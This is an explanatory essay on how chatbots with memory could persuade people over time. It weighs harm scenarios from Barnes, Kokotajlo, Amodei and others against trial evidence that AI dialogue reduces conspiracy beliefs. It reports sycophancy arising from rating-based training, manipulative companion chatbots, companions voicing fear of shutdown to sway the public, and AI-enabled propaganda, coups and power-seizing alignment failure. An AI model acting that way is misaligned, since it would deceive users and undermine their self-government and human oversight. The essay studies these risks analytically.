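# Personalised, long-running persuasion by AI: the cases for harm and for benefit

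## How a chatbot can know a person and argue with them over time

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that hold written or spoken conversations. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Early versions started every conversation with no information about the user. Since 2024 the main companies have added memory, which carries information about a user from earlier conversations into later ones. With memory, a chatbot can personalise its answers more fully, adapting them to what it has stored or can infer about the user. People now ask chatbots about politics, health, money and family, sometimes over months, and this has started a debate about how far a chatbot could change its users' beliefs.

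Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. They do so partly because an AI told to change someone's mind will probably mix sound argument with trickery, and the two can be hard to tell apart, for example when a speaker picks only the facts that suit the case.

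### What a chatbot holds about its user

The most obvious source of personal information is the current conversation. Someone who asks for help with a letter to her landlord reveals that she rents, probably where she lives, and perhaps that she is short of money. A chatbot without memory across conversations can't use those details once she opens a new chat.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates to April 2024, kept a list of separate facts. It usually saved a fact only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes its own description of the user, and in June 2026 the company began rolling out a much stronger version. The newer system also revises old entries, so the planned trip to Singapore is recorded as a past one once July is over. Claude, by contrast,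 has saved short files on particular topics during the chat itself since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions a changed deadline in one conversation, Claude has the new date in the next.

These changes shifted much of the record-keeping from the user to the software. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed ChatGPT memories and found that the system had created 96% of them unprompted. Users can still write a profile of themselves in a settings box that OpenAI calls custom instructions, but most of what a chatbot stores about them will be things they mentioned in passing.

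A chatbot with access to a user's other accounts can learn much more than their chats contain. With the user's permission, Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, search history and YouTube. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks Meta AI to suggest a weekend outing. Meta AI suggests a country music show, based on the home town on her Facebook profile, the videos she has watched lately and a memory that she has a partner and two small children.

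Finally, a chatbot can infer things a user has never disclosed. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two widely used models on posts from Reddit and the website Debate.org, and both could reliably identify a writer's political side even from discussions that were not explicitly political. Inferences are sometimes wrong, and a mistaken profile shapes the chatbot's answers just as a correct one does. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known faults in Gemini's personalisation, including one where a user buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets concert suggestions as if they were a fan.

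The companies differ in how they handle sensitive subjects and how much of the record they show users. The table compares three products as of late 2026, based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What memory draws on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected apps | Topics saved during chats; on paid plans, also a search of old chats |
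| Politics, health, religion | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Can shape answers if the user mentions them | Stay out of memory unless the user opts in |
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit details | An editable summary, for eligible users | A list of all saved topics, each editable |
| After the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise | Memory entries from that chat remain |

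Gemini's memory summary arrived only in November 2026. Google officially offers it to paying adults in the United States, though *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it worked on a free account abroad. By default, Claude keeps political views out of its stored record, but it can still pick them up within a single conversation, and a paying user can have it search old chats in which the subject came up.

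### From a stored note to the next answer

A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while a person talks to it. Each reply depends on the text that the surrounding software passes to the model at that moment. Memory works by adding to this text.

Take a town that plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. A woman who owns a bakery there has been using a chatbot to write invoices and plan her delivery rounds. The process then runs roughly as follows:

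1. During or after these chats, a model writes a short summary: she runs a bakery in the town centre, delivers by van, and worries about costs.
2. The software stores the summary with her account.
3. A week later she opens a new chat and asks whether the charge is a good idea.
4. The software assembles a single input from the company's standing instructions, the stored summary and her question.
5. The model generates its answer word by word, each word fitting everything in that input. Vans, deliveries and passing trade are now likely to come up, where another user might have read about air quality or bus times.

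Nothing in her question mentioned the bakery. She may not notice that the answer would have been different for her neighbour.

OpenAI published a real comparison of ChatGPT's answers with memory off and on. A user asked what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. With memory off, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which equipment was compatible. With memory on, it named the user's camera, housing and two types of flash, and recommended a particular trigger.

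A summary is short enough to go into every input, but a lifetime of email is too long. Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and according to Venkatachary, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore searches the person's data for whatever seems relevant to the question and puts a selection into the model's input. Claude's search of old chats works on the same principle, known as retrieval-augmented generation. The selection matters a great deal because the model cannot use a fact that never reaches its input.

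Political answers also change when memory is on. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions through their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 American midterm elections. Each question was asked twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, so the repeats were needed to judge whether a difference came from memory. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory. One Republican in Ohio, who cared most about the price of prescription drugs, asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. The audit measured only what the answers contained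 and did not test whether they changed anybody's vote.

### What a conversation can do that a leaflet cannot

The writer of a leaflet in favour of the charge has to guess what readers will object to. If the leaflet is about clean air and the baker is worried about her vans, it does not address her concern, and the writer does not find out. An advertiser who knows her age and occupation can make a better guess, but she still cannot reply to the advertisement.

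A chatbot gets the objection from her directly. It can ask what her deliveries cost, answer that point, and move to another argument if she is unconvinced. Jones and Bergen add that a chatbot can hold an argument back until it has learned enough to present it well. They also note that a model's broad training may include unusual versions of a belief, and replies to them, that an ordinary opponent would never have come across. If the chatbot has memory, it can return to the subject three months later, when the charge has begun and she asks for help with her accounts, and compare her delivery costs with what she had feared.

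Discussions of AI persuasion often conflate three changes: more information about the person, more turns (exchanges within one conversation), and longer duration (repeated contact over days and weeks). Each can occur without the others. A targeted advertisement uses information about the person but allows no turns. A long argument with a stranger on a train has many turns, but no prior information about the stranger and no later contact. A daily newspaper reaches its readers for decades but prints the same words for all of them.

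Separating the effect of memory from the effect of daily contact takes deliberate design, as a trial at Google DeepMind shows. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 people who each discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, a model summarised all the sessions so far at the end of each day, and the researchers added that summary to the chatbot's instructions for the next day. A second group's chatbot used a questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand. A third group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, at nearly the same rate. If the researchers had followed only the group with memory, they could easily have attributed the increase to memory rather than to talking to the same program every day.

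Even so, the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of memory. On the first day, before there were any memories to use, the memory group reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suspect this was because the chatbot had extra instructions on how to personalise from the start. A company that switches on memory in a real product may likewise be changing more than the facts the chatbot has about the user.

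### How researchers measure persuasion

People change their minds for many reasons, and those who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. Experiments deal with both problems by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 adults in the town with the planned charge, and a computer randomly splits them into two groups of 500. The treated group talks to a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the control group talks to the same chatbot about cooking. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and stubbornness, apart from small chance differences. After the conversations, everyone rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100.

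If the treated group averages 56 and the control group 50, the effect is 6 percentage points. Researchers use the same unit for the share of people who do something. If 47% of the treated group and 42% of the control group sign a petition for the charge, the effect is 5 percentage points.

Scales differ between studies, so researchers often convert an effect into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If ratings of the charge have an SD of 24 points, a 6-point shift is 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25 SD. On a question where people agree more closely, with an SD of 12 points, the same shift is 0.5 SD. Converting back to the original scale helps where possible. In the Princeton audit, the difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 SD larger than the difference between two answers without memory. That is about a tenth of a point on the judges'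 seven-point scale.

The same method can isolate any of the three changes. To test the effect of personal information, researchers would have both groups argue with the chatbot about the charge for the same amount of time, but give the chatbot a file on each participant in only one group. To test duration, they would vary how many weeks the chats continued and ask participants for ratings again some time after the last chat.

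Detecting a small difference takes a very large study. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 24, the margin of error on the invented result is about 3 points either way, so an effect of 6 points is easy to detect. But if a personal file added only one point to the chatbot's effect, researchers would need around 9,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial around differences of 0.30 SD, or about 7 points on the scale used here. A trial of that size can find no significant difference even when a small one exists.

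People disagree widely about what such experiments will find and what would follow for society. Some fear that whoever controls a chatbot that millions of people confide in will gain power over what those people believe. Others look forward to a patient, well-informed adviser for everyone, including people who could never have afforded one. Sceptics expect little effect either way, because advertisers and campaigners have been refining persuasion for generations and AI-written arguments on opposing sides may cancel each other out.

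## The case that such systems will harm self-government and free thought

The pessimists agree with the sceptics that most political persuasion achieves very little. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She found only small measurable effects of propaganda, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. Barnes thinks this is partly because persuaders' time is scarce, but a chatbot's time costs very little.

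The harm that pessimists fear follows if five things are true:

1. Long personal contact moves people much more than broadcast messages do, and until now there have been too few persuaders to supply it.
2. Chatbots can supply it to almost everyone, and many people will come to trust them.
3. Someone can steer this influence, or commercial training will steer it without anyone intending to.
4. The influence lasts, and rival influences do not cancel it out.
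5. People who form their opinions in this way can no longer govern themselves or correct their mistakes.

### The shortage of personal time

A campaign that wanted to give a million voters half an hour of conversation each week would need 12,500 canvassers talking for 40 hours a week, so campaigns send leaflets and buy advertisements instead. Friends and partners do spend that much time with a person, and Barnes expects them to influence the person's views much more than campaigns do. An AI with ordinary powers of persuasion could therefore have a large effect if people spent enough time with it. She compares such an AI to an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

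Barnes admits that good data on the influence of friends and partners are hard to get. Couples often share political views, but people also tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so the similarity does not show that one partner changed the other's views. Her premise about this influence is plausible, but she offers little direct evidence for it.

She describes two products that could take advantage of this contact. The first is an AI companion with a personality made to suit one user, who can talk to it as much as he likes. After some months he is attached to it and wants to keep talking. The opinions it expresses influence his as a partner's would, but whoever controls the companion can choose them.

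The second is an assistant, which gains influence by being competent. Suppose the baker's chatbot gets her invoices, tax dates and delivery routes right month after month. She can check those answers, because a wrong one soon costs her money. She has no such check on its prediction of what the new charge will do to the town's trade over ten years, but by now she trusts the chatbot more than she trusts her friends. She lets it summarise the local news. Moving to a rival would mean starting again with a program that has no record of her business.

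Barnes also considered a much stronger persuader. For each system, she roughly estimated the probability that developers could build it at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, given about $100 million of work beyond general progress in AI. She called her estimates "very made-up numbers".

| System | What happens with about half of the people who use it | Barnes's estimate |
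|---|---|---|
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news | 30% |
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may be lying | 15% |

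An AI persuader can keep influencing a person without changing them permanently, as long as the person trusts it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

Barnes wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared. The technical half of her scenario has since become ordinary, as chatbots now have memory and can connect to users' accounts, but this doesn't settle whether people defer to them in the way she feared.

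### Influence with or without a plan

Governments, advertisers and ideological groups would have reasons to use such systems. Barnes also argues that a company could end up with a manipulative chatbot without intending to. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers over others, a stage known as post-training. Persuasion is easy to reward because developers can ask people what they think after a chat. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Correct explanations are harder to reward because an expert has to check them. If developers rely on customers' ratings instead, they will tend to produce a model that tells people what they want to hear, a fault known as sycophancy.

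Her central forecast for the mid-2020s was that assistants would give users strong arguments for what they already believed and weak versions of the other side's, because those answers earned the best ratings. The baker would read that the charge will ruin small shops, while a cyclist across the street would read that it will save lives. Such sycophancy fixes people in the views they already hold, which is a different harm from propaganda, which moves people towards one view. A chatbot that agrees with all its users is a poor tool for changing their minds. Pessimists worry about both harms, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

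In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, so their definition also doesn't require intent. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended to convince him. Another is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose designers aimed for as many turns per session as possible. A study by its developers found an average of 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

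Long conversations give an AI openings to influence a user's opinions, though they do not prove that anyone's opinions have changed. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user whose virtual partner asks what he thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. Unlike an attack advertisement, the partner can raise whichever doubt is most likely to trouble that particular user. The same partner might also answer a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that had paid for the mention.

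### How private influence could become public control

Barnes expects AI persuasion to affect society through competition between ideologies, especially political and religious ones. Ideologies tend to grow when their followers recruit others and raise their children as believers. At present, some children leave, converts learn only part of the doctrine, and people notice when it doesn't match what they see. A tireless AI tutor or companion could teach the doctrine accurately and answer each doubt. An ideology's success would then depend less on whether it was true and more on how aggressively its followers spread it.

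Fear of other people's AI would give believers another reason to isolate themselves. Parents who worried that a rival system might manipulate their children could restrict them to chatbots that shared the family's views. At the extreme, Barnes foresees either isolated groups that can barely cooperate or an authoritarian government that nobody can remove from power. In both cases, society would lose much of its ability to notice its mistakes, including moral ones, while also having to manage dangerous new technologies.

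She thinks there is probably a point of no return, after which persuasive systems are so common that the people who control them can use them to take over any effort to make AI truthful. In one of her pessimistic scenarios, companies facing regulation they dislike use their companion chatbots to win public sympathy, and users hear that their companion is afraid of being modified or shut down.

Burtell and Woodside describe a more direct loss of control. If AI systems became more persuasive than, say, 99% of humans and held most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs would follow the systems' output. That output would reflect the wishes of a few administrators or whatever the systems' incentives rewarded, such as customers who are easy to predict and profitable to serve. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but much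 less reason to avoid falsehoods that users are unlikely to catch.

An election restrains a government only if voters form their opinions at least partly outside its influence. If they take their opinions from an AI system that the government controls, their votes mostly reflect what the government has told them.

Burtell and Woodside present the 99% figure as a condition and do not predict when AI will meet it. They also say AI might persuade less well than people do because it has no body language or first-hand experience, and because many users distrust the company or government behind it. Their evidence that persuasion works best when it is personal is thin. They cite a consumer survey in which 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise, but this does not show that personalisation changes beliefs.

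Barnes judged the danger from persuasion to be "maybe 10x smaller" than that from standard alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and seizes power to achieve them. AI capable of that might arrive soon after persuasive chatbots, and manipulation would then be just one of its methods. Because the two dangers overlap, she also estimated that about a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion. She warned that past worries about a decline in public reasoning had mostly been wrong.

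### Ordinary propaganda may be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the leading comment under Barnes's post, thought she had focused too much on exotic possibilities. In *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), he had already predicted that societies would gradually get worse at reasoning together while defences improved alongside the tools, and he did not expect AI to drive the world insane.

The comment describes a world without impressive chatbots. In it, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, so one censor with good software does what used to take hundreds of people or more. Journalists, speechwriters, officials and the designers of recommendation algorithms use AI to make and select messages better suited to each recipient. Kokotajlo supposes that in 2020 each weekly hour of ideological material moved a person two percentile points along the political spectrum, and that AI doubles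 this. Five hours a week would then move someone 20 points instead of 10.

Kokotajlo invented those numbers to illustrate the point and offers no measurements to support them, but his version answers the objection that rival persuaders will cancel each other out. Movements with the newest tools would gain influence while their rivals lacked them, and a government that can delete its opponents' messages has no need to out-argue them. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* similarly suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content. If so, a finding that chatbots persuade no better than a good pamphlet would be only mildly reassuring, because AI-generated messages would still be cheaper and more numerous, and in some countries nobody could reply to them.

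### Arguing with something that has nothing at stake

In a Project Syndicate commentary also printed in the *Taipei Times* (2024), Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse object that persuasive chatbots distort reasoned discussion. They consider the capacity to change minds through such discussion central to democracy. They argue that a chatbot takes essentially no emotional or physical risk when it tries to convince someone, and has very little capacity to change its own position in return. A user may get it to concede a point, but they distinguish agreement in the moment from a change of belief.

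The claim about changing position fits the fact that a conversation doesn't change a chatbot's parameters. If the baker finds a flaw in the case for the charge, the chatbot may agree with her and then make the same case to her neighbour a minute later. A chatbot with memory may take her objection into account next time, but only with her. A human canvasser who heard the same good objection at forty doors might report it to the campaign or begin to doubt the policy. The company could retrain its model on such conversations, but that might only make the chatbot better at answering the objection.

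The claim that the persuader risks nothing is truer of the program than of its owner, which could lose customers if people caught it slanting its chatbot. One-sided persuasion is also not new, since books and television advertisements do not change in response to a good objection either. But a chatbot's replies look like part of a discussion, so they can suggest an openness to objections that readers do not expect from a book.

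European policymakers first responded by requiring labels that tell people when they are dealing with AI. Esposito and his co-writers doubt that these labels protect anyone. They point to ELIZA, a simple chatbot at MIT in the 1960s, whose users formed emotional connections with it and credited it with human thought even though they knew it was a program. They argue that this attachment makes people easier to manipulate. The ELIZA example is evidence that labels do not prevent attachment, but not that attached users adopt a chatbot's political opinions.

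### Influence over months and years

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discusses AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks that if such an AI were part of people's daily lives and could model and influence them over months or years, it could probably brainwash many of them, perhaps most, into any ideology its controller wanted. He worries about TikTok as a channel for Chinese government propaganda, but considers a personal agent with years of knowledge about its user far more powerful.

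A ruler could use such agents to keep people loyal under repression that would normally make them rebel. Amodei adds that AI propaganda and AI surveillance might together be enough to take over a country, without any clear moment when other states would notice and respond. Defences against propaganda may improve, but he expects them to work only for people who have comparably powerful AI.

His evidence from existing systems is "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy use of chatbots. Such cases suggest that chatbots can affect some people profoundly, but they do not show that anyone can lead most people to a belief chosen in advance. Barnes drew this distinction in 2021, saying that people can hold a wildly false belief with complete conviction, for example after brain damage, but that inducing one particular belief in one particular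 person seems much harder. She allowed that beliefs about whom to trust may be unusually easy to manipulate, which might be part of how cults work.

Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal. But some have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users, and Amodei warns that they could brainwash those users through their products. He suggests that companies publicly commit not to do this, and he considers mass propaganda with AI entirely illegitimate for democratic governments too.

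A small group within a company or government could pose the danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few senior officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman persuasion and other advanced capabilities, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

### Which premises researchers can test

Most of the argument can be tested. Researchers can measure whether long contact moves people more than broadcast messages by randomly assigning some people to months of conversation with a chatbot, others to the same arguments as fixed text, and a control group to neither. They can test the assistant scenario by giving participants a chatbot that is reliable on matters they can check, then seeing whether participants accept its mistakes on matters they can't. Audits like the one at Princeton can show whether a product's answers lean one way. Researchers can also let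 people talk to chatbots on both sides of a question and ask for their opinions again weeks later.

Any of these tests could go against the pessimists. If the effects faded within days even with continued use, or if two opposed chatbots left people's views unchanged, Barnes's account of how private conversations lead to public control would look doubtful. Kokotajlo's account might still hold, since a censor can remove the opposing side.

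The claim that AI will help ideologies pass intact from parents to children can also be tested, but doing so would take decades. Kokotajlo proposed collecting historical data on the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda, which could at least show whether AI is changing the trend.

Experiments cannot fully settle whether people who form their opinions with a chatbot still govern themselves, because that is partly a question of values. Suppose a chatbot persuades the whole town to support the charge, using accurate figures and fair arguments. Someone who thinks self-government means citizens reasoning with one another will see a loss, while someone who cares only that citizens have good reasons for their votes may not.

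Amodei's prediction is especially hard to test because it concerns AI more capable than the systems he could observe when he wrote, so a weak effect from an existing chatbot would not refute it. Researchers can still measure whether each new generation of models is more persuasive than the last over the same period of contact. If models kept improving at other tasks but did not become more persuasive, the prediction would become much harder to believe.

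## The case that such systems will make people better informed

Optimists also start from the shortage of personal time that Barnes described, but their concern is that it leaves false beliefs unanswered. People who believe something false usually have reasons, and hardly anyone has both the time and the knowledge to answer those reasons one by one. A friend may know why someone doubts a vaccine but not know the safety data. A chatbot can ask for the reasons, draw on some knowledge of almost any subject, and continue for as long as the person likes. If many false beliefs survive because nobody has answered them properly, such a program could correct errors that mass media have not corrected.

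Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this idea. Psychologists have often argued that people believe them to satisfy needs such as certainty, control or belonging to a group, in which case evidence should do little to change their minds.

### Answering a believer's own evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence.

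Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to discuss either the theory or a neutral topic with the model. They told everyone that they were talking to an AI. When the topic was the theory, the model received the person's evidence and rating and an instruction to talk them out of the belief. Someone who doubted the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave would therefore get an answer about the flag. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

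In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. In the second study, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treated group. Ten days and two months later, average belief among the first study's participants had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. There was still a lasting effect even assuming that the 14% who missed the follow-up had all returned to their original belief.

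The conversations also reduced belief in political conspiracy theories, including claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. Belief fell less among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, by about 6 points with a wide margin of error. Belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered fell by about 3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

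In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. The point estimates above come from the original analysis. The main result holds after the correction, with belief falling by about 20% and the drop still present two months later. But nearly three-quarters of the treated participants in the first study still leaned towards their theory after the conversation. Most had become less sure of it but had not given it up.

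### What the later trials add

Other trials have found the same effect in harder conditions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested chatbot conversations with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when conspiracy theories about it were still forming. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The conversations reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a fixed fact sheet or a chat about something else. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) checked whether people were deferring to a machine they thought impartial. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the effect did not depend on whether participants thought the chatbot was a machine or a person.

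Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg keep a running review of randomised trials on AI and accurate belief, the AI Trials Observatory. Its first release, in November 2026, reported an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 SD across nine trials, well below the 1.15 and 0.79 SD in the two original studies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite the 0.45 SD average in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

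Part of such a gap can come from which standard deviation (SD) is used to express the effect. In trials that admit only believers, ratings start bunched in the top half of the scale and spread out once some people change their minds. In one group in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the SD was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after it. The group's average fall of 10.9 points is therefore 0.70 SD using the first figure and 0.44 SD using the second. In points, most of the effects reported here lie between 10 and 17.

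*Just the Facts* tested which part of the conversation produced the effect by changing one feature of the original method at a time, with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| AI's answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
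| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change, which left the model without facts, clearly weakened the effect. The model used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead, and these did little. The groups were too small to reveal modest differences between the other versions, but the result still supports the optimists' case. A chatbot that openly declares its purpose, or has no instruction to persuade, seems to correct beliefs about as well as one designed to persuade.

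A second study gives less support to the idea that patience matters. The researchers gave some participants a single message answering their stated reasons, with no chance to reply. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 in the control group. The single message had roughly 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 100%. Because the message addressed each person's own evidence, the study does not show that a general leaflet would have worked as well. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people can do that for whichever theory a stranger names.

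These chatbots worked from what the participant had just written, without months of memory. Those words may be most of the information they needed to address a factual belief.

### Prejudice and divided groups

Prejudice is harder to reduce with facts, because dislike of a group is only partly a belief about it. In deep canvassing, the best-known human method, canvassers have long conversations with people and encourage them to see a situation from someone else's side. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, sent 56 canvassers to talk to 501 voters in South Florida. Prejudice against transgender people fell substantially, and the effect lasted three months. But the method needs skilled people and a lot of their time.

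In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could come close to such results. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to discuss transgender rights with Americans by text message, matching its arguments to each person's moral values. The model would make one case to someone who cares most about fairness and another to someone who cares most about liberty.

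In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI talk with 1,108 Americans about either immigration or smartphones. Those who discussed immigration showed 0.12 SD less prejudice and more support for pro-immigration policies. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) also reports a shift in this direction. An effect of 0.12 SD is about a quarter of the average effect for conspiracy theories, which fits the finding that facts account for most of the persuasion. Even so, a cheap conversation with a small effect could matter if millions of people had it.

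Another objection to these trials is that someone who opposes a policy on transgender rights or immigration may simply disagree with it, without being prejudiced. Researchers who count a move towards their preferred policy as an improvement have taken a side, which is easier to justify when the belief they are trying to change is that the moon landing was faked.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that mediates between people instead of taking a side. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions gain legitimacy from free and open discussion. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether the voting age should be lower. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and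 a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement.

Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms rather than just restating the majority's opinion. The main findings also held in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

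A margin of 56 to 44 is modest, and people can like a statement without understanding the issue any better. The participants also never argued with one another directly, since all their exchanges passed through the software. The Habermas Machine does partly address the complaint from Esposito and his co-writers about persuaders with nothing at stake, because it has no position of its own and a good objection from one member changes the text that everyone else reads.

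### An adviser that works for its user

The larger hope is for an assistant that helps one person with all the questions a citizen faces. Suppose the baker's town holds a referendum on its charge for drivers, and the proposal comes with 40 pages of exemptions. Her assistant finds that small vans enter free before seven in the morning, works out how much she would pay in a year, and explains why parents at the school on the main road support the charge. When she reads in a leaflet that half the town's shops will close, the assistant traces the number to a survey of a dozen shopkeepers. It can also write to the council for her to ask for a later cut-off. Wealthy people and companies already pay lawyers and lobbyists for this kind of help.

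Amodei made a version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about fifteen months before he warned that AI could brainwash people. He imagined a well-informed AI that would help each citizen get everything the law entitles them to and understand confusing rules. He also hoped that AI could gather citizens' opinions and find compromises between them, and that people under dictatorships could carry an AI adviser on peaceful resistance that their governments could not block. The two essays are compatible because both the danger and the benefit come from a capable AI that knows its user well, which in the hopeful essay works for that user. If he is right that only people with comparably powerful AI will be able to resist AI propaganda, a loyal adviser would also be their main protection against it.

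In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar focus on whose interests AI assistants serve. They expect assistants run by the big platforms to extend those companies' surveillance of their customers and power over them, and they call for assistants that users control.

Results from ordinary use are encouraging but less dramatic than those from the conspiracy trials. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in Britain, which found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election for information relevant to their choice. In trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did. People who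 would have searched anyway therefore became no more accurate by using AI. The benefit would come from people who find asking a chatbot easier than searching, and the trials did not measure how many such people there are.

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers should always compare chatbots with what people would have done otherwise. The baker's alternative might be an official guide or an angry post in a local Facebook group. A chatbot with a few faults could be better than the post but worse than the guide.

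Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots in August 2026 about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. Multiple models repeated misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. The near-perfect accuracy in the 2024 conspiracy trials was on theories that people had mostly been arguing about for years, so a model had plenty of good rebuttals to learn from. Voters cannot expect the same reliability when they ask about a video posted that morning.

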